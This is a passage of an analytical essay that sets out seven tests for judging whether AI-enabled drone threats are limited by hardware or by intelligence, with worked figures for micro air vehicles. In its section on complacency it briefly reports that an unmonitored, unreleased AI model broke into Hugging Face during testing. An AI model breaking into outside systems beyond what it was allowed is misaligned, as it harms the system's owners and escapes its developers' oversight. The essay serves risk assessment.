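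### Seven tests

The seven tests below combine the most useful parts of these documents with evidence from small robots, past forecasts and other weapons. They are not any organisation's official procedure. An assessor can use them to decide whether a capability is hardware-limited or intelligence-limited, for whom, and for how long.

### Test 1: State the capability in numbers

A threat described only as "insect-sized drones" is too vague to test. A threat model should specify the drone's mass, its flight time, the wind it must cope with, and the sensors and computers it must carry. It should also specify how many drones the actor needs and by when, and what money, skills and workshop the actor has.

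Companies already define parts of their misuse threat models fairly precisely. For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs, and asks whether a model could replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. A threat model for a micro air vehicle needs equally precise performance figures.

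### Test 2: Compare it with the physical bound and the best part yet built

Suppose a robot of about 1 g had to hover for 30 minutes on the energy that Lu and colleagues' robot used in its longest flight. It could draw only about 53 mW. Momentum theory gives a minimum of 14 mW for a 1 g craft whose wings or rotor cover a disc 5 cm across. The flight is therefore physically possible, with nearly four times the minimum power available, but Lu and colleagues' robot, the best so far, draws about 400 mW, more than seven times the available power.

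The comparison should use parts of the right size, because nobody has shown that a 350 mg battery can match the best full-sized cells.

The assessor should also state the assumptions behind the bound. Doubling the disc's width halves the ideal power, so the 14 mW limit applies only to 1 g machines with the original disc size. Simon Newcomb's argument against human flight failed because he treated one design assumption as a law of nature.

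### Test 3: Suppose a perfect design and perfect software were free

The assessor assumes that the actor already has the best possible design and software, then lists everything the actor would still have to buy, make or practise. If the actor can't get a part, material or machine on the list, the capability is hardware-limited for that actor.

The list should include every missing item, not just the first. If a robot lacks both a battery and a durable wing hinge, a new battery alone won't make it fly for long. Manual skill should have its own entry, because a beginner may not be able to follow even clear instructions.

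Nobody knows exactly how well a perfect design would perform, so the assessor needs a range. Suppose engineers think the best use of today's parts would reduce the robot's power consumption to between 100 and 200 mW. A 30-minute hover, which requires 53 mW or less, is then hardware-limited across the whole range. If their range is 40 to 200 mW, the verdict is "undetermined".

### Test 4: Estimate the experiments, manufacture and time needed

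AI can save time by designing each version faster or by reducing the number of versions needed, and the second may save much more. Suppose a team needs ten versions of a new wing hinge, and each takes one week to design, three to make and one to test, for a total of 50 weeks. An AI that designs each version instantly cuts this to 40 weeks, but an AI that designs no faster and needs only four versions cuts it to 20.

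A forecast of swarms depends on production as much as on the first successful flight, so production needs its own estimate. If a trained builder takes two days to assemble each robot, a thousand robots will take that person about nine years. To finish sooner, a team would have to train more people or automate the assembly.

### Test 5: Look for a substitute that avoids the limit

An actor rarely needs one particular machine, so the assessor should ask whether a heavier craft, a different source of energy or several short flights would do the same job. If so, the assessor should redo the threat model for the substitute, using its mass, flight time and other figures.

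The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that people who intend harm may already have tools that suit them better than an AI model, in which case restricting the model would do little to reduce the threat.

### Test 6: Name the hardware result that would reopen the verdict

A verdict about hardware can go out of date when someone invents a better part, so the assessor should write down in advance which measured result would require a new assessment.

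Companies already do something similar for AI capabilities. OpenAI records foreseeable conditions that could invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways its argument about misaligned models could be wrong, such as models having stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

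For the 30-minute robot, a 350 mg battery that delivered about 570 watt-hours per kilogram would be enough even at today's power use. A battery that delivered half as much energy per kilogram would also be enough if the robot's power use fell by half. Either change alone should prompt a new assessment, since only a factor of two would then remain. Researchers usually publish such results, but a secret programme could achieve them without outsiders knowing.

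### Test 7: Weigh a false reassurance against a false alarm

An assessor can wrongly dismiss a real threat or wrongly raise an alarm about one that can't happen yet. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a fraction e of a harm H, and there is a chance p that the hardware-limited verdict is wrong. The precaution is worth its cost if

p × e × H > C

If the harm would cost 20 times as much as the precaution, and the precaution would prevent all of it, the precaution is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 5%. If it would prevent only a quarter of the harm, the chance has to exceed 20%. Restricting an AI model may prevent little of the harm from a hardware-limited threat, because the actor can wait for the missing component and get the design elsewhere.

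OpenAI prefers to risk false alarms. It has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This makes sense for intelligence-limited threats, where harm could follow soon after a model's release. With a hardware-limited threat, developers usually have more time to notice a mistake, because someone still has to make the parts. False alarms also take money and effort. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20% to the computing it requires.

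### Three flying machines

The table applies the tests to three machines, judged only on endurance, sensing and autonomy. The times are rough estimates that assume a capable engineering team.

| Test | Self-sufficient robot under 1 g | Reconnaissance craft of 30–70 g | Quadcopter of about 1 kg with onboard navigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Capability | 30 minutes outdoors in a light breeze, with its own battery, sensors and computer | 25 minutes outdoors with a camera, finding its way without a pilot | 20 minutes, finding its way through a building without a pilot |
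| 2. Physical bound and best yet | Physics allows it; the best battery flight is about 4 minutes, indoors and without steering | Physics allows it; piloted craft already fly this long, and a 27 g drone has navigated indoor obstacle courses | Physics allows it; ordinary drones fly for tens of minutes, and one has navigated an office |
| 3. Still missing with a free design | A much better small battery, or much more efficient actuators and circuits; for most actors, also a workshop | Possibly a lighter camera and computer board | Nothing that shops don't sell |
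| 4. Experiments, manufacture and time | New parts and many handmade prototypes; probably years | Flight tests in varied light and weather; probably months | Software tests on a finished drone; probably weeks |
| 5. Substitute | A larger drone, unless tiny size is essential | A larger quadcopter, or a pilot with a radio link | A pilot, where the radio link works |
| 6. What would reopen the verdict | A 350 mg battery that delivers half of what the flight needs, or a robot that uses half the power | A much lighter navigation board | No new part; better or cheaper navigation software changes who can do it |
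| 7. Balance of errors | Low-cost monitoring is justified; strict limits on AI models probably aren't yet | Test new models for navigation skill | False reassurance is the greater danger, because software spreads quickly |
| Verdict | Hardware-limited | Piloted flight already exists; autonomy is mostly intelligence-limited | Intelligence-limited; skilled programmers can already do it |

The verdict on the robot under a gram depends on the 30 minutes, since a one-minute flight may be intelligence-limited for the best-equipped laboratories.

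A different motor might make even 30-minute flights possible without better batteries. CoulombFly, the solar-powered aircraft with an electrostatic motor, has a propulsion system that lifts about ten times as much per watt as Lu and colleagues' robot. If someone built a version under a gram with the same efficiency, today's small batteries might power it for half an hour. It would still have to carry sensors and fly in wind, and CoulombFly itself weighs over 4 g and uses a propeller 10 cm across. But such a motor would be a good reason to reconsider the verdict, and an assessor who tracked only batteries would miss it.

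For the reconnaissance craft, autonomy looks mainly like a software problem at 70 g, but at 30 g the weight of the electronics may still be the limit. The drone that navigated indoor obstacle courses carried a camera and computer board weighing 12 g. That is over a third of the mass of the 33 g Black Hornet 3 but only about a sixth of the mass of the 70 g Black Hornet 4, so adding the same equipment would shorten the smaller craft's flight much more.

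The 1 kg quadcopter is the simplest to classify. It can easily lift a computer, and Andon Labs staff, with help from coding agents, have already written software that guided an ordinary drone through an office. AI would make the most difference to people who can neither write such software nor get it from someone else. Evaluators could measure that difference in a controlled trial with drones that anyone can buy.

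These verdicts also show why a threat model shouldn't have a single entry for "AI-enabled drones". A new navigation model could greatly change what someone can do with a quadcopter but wouldn't extend the endurance of a robot weighing under a gram. A better microbattery would extend that robot's endurance but make little difference to the quadcopter.

### The risk of complacency

An organisation that labels a threat hardware-limited may stop paying attention to it. This concern is reasonable, because people can leave out safeguards when they estimate a danger to be low. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

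The label could also hide the effect of AI on hardware research. Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research. It considers this field easier to assess than the others and likely to suit its models' strengths, and it argues that faster AI research could make all the other threats develop sooner. These reasons are sensible, but a model might become very good at designing batteries or actuators without triggering this threshold. At each review, assessors could ask battery and robotics laboratories whether AI has shortened the time between an idea and a working part. If it has, the time estimate in the threat model should fall even if no new part has appeared yet.

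Assessors can still use the hardware-limited label despite these dangers, but they should give each verdict an expiry date and specify a result that would reopen it. OpenAI's approach to nuclear threats suggests that an organisation can recognise a physical barrier without ignoring the threat. The company still plans to develop threat models for nuclear weapons and consult national security specialists. It is an open question whether the label makes staff less careful in practice. A company could study this by checking how often staff return to threats they have labelled.

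If a threat model omits the label and treats a robot that nobody can build like software that anyone can copy, evaluators may spend scarce time on the robot. They may also recommend the wrong safeguard, such as training a model to refuse questions about wing design when the obstacle is the battery.

### The shortage of engineering knowledge

The people who assess AI models may not know enough about batteries, actuators or flight to apply these tests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that developers may lack the expertise to assess some risks, or access to people who have it. It gives the example of chemical and biological weapons, where experts may closely guard the information. An AI company is also unlikely to employ someone who has built an insect-scale robot.

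Hiring experts helps, but their estimation method also matters. RAND's workshop of experts overestimated a tiny robot's flight time about 70-fold, while the Lincoln Laboratory engineers did much better by adding up the masses and losses of parts that existed or nearly existed. A person without engineering training can check most of the arithmetic in such an estimate. Choosing realistic figures is harder, so people who have recently built the machine or its parts should supply them.

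These engineers can be biased too. Someone who raises money for tiny robots may be too hopeful about the next battery, while someone who has struggled with one design for years may see its problems as permanent. Assessors can reduce both errors by asking for measurements before opinions, questioning engineers separately and publishing the whole range of answers. They can also ask each engineer which single part would have to improve, and by how much. If several engineers agree that a flight is impossible but name different missing parts, they probably understand the problem less well than their agreement suggests.

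Existing review procedures could allow this. Anthropic selects outside reviewers for their experience evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, but it may also divide a Risk Report among reviewers with different expertise. A battery engineer could therefore review a claim about batteries without having to judge the rest.

Outside engineers can't get the facts they need to assess some weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, so a company should leave detailed judgements about them to government specialists. The facts about small flying machines are usually public. When they aren't, as with the mosquito-sized robot on Chinese television, an assessor should record the capability as unverified and ask for a flight time.
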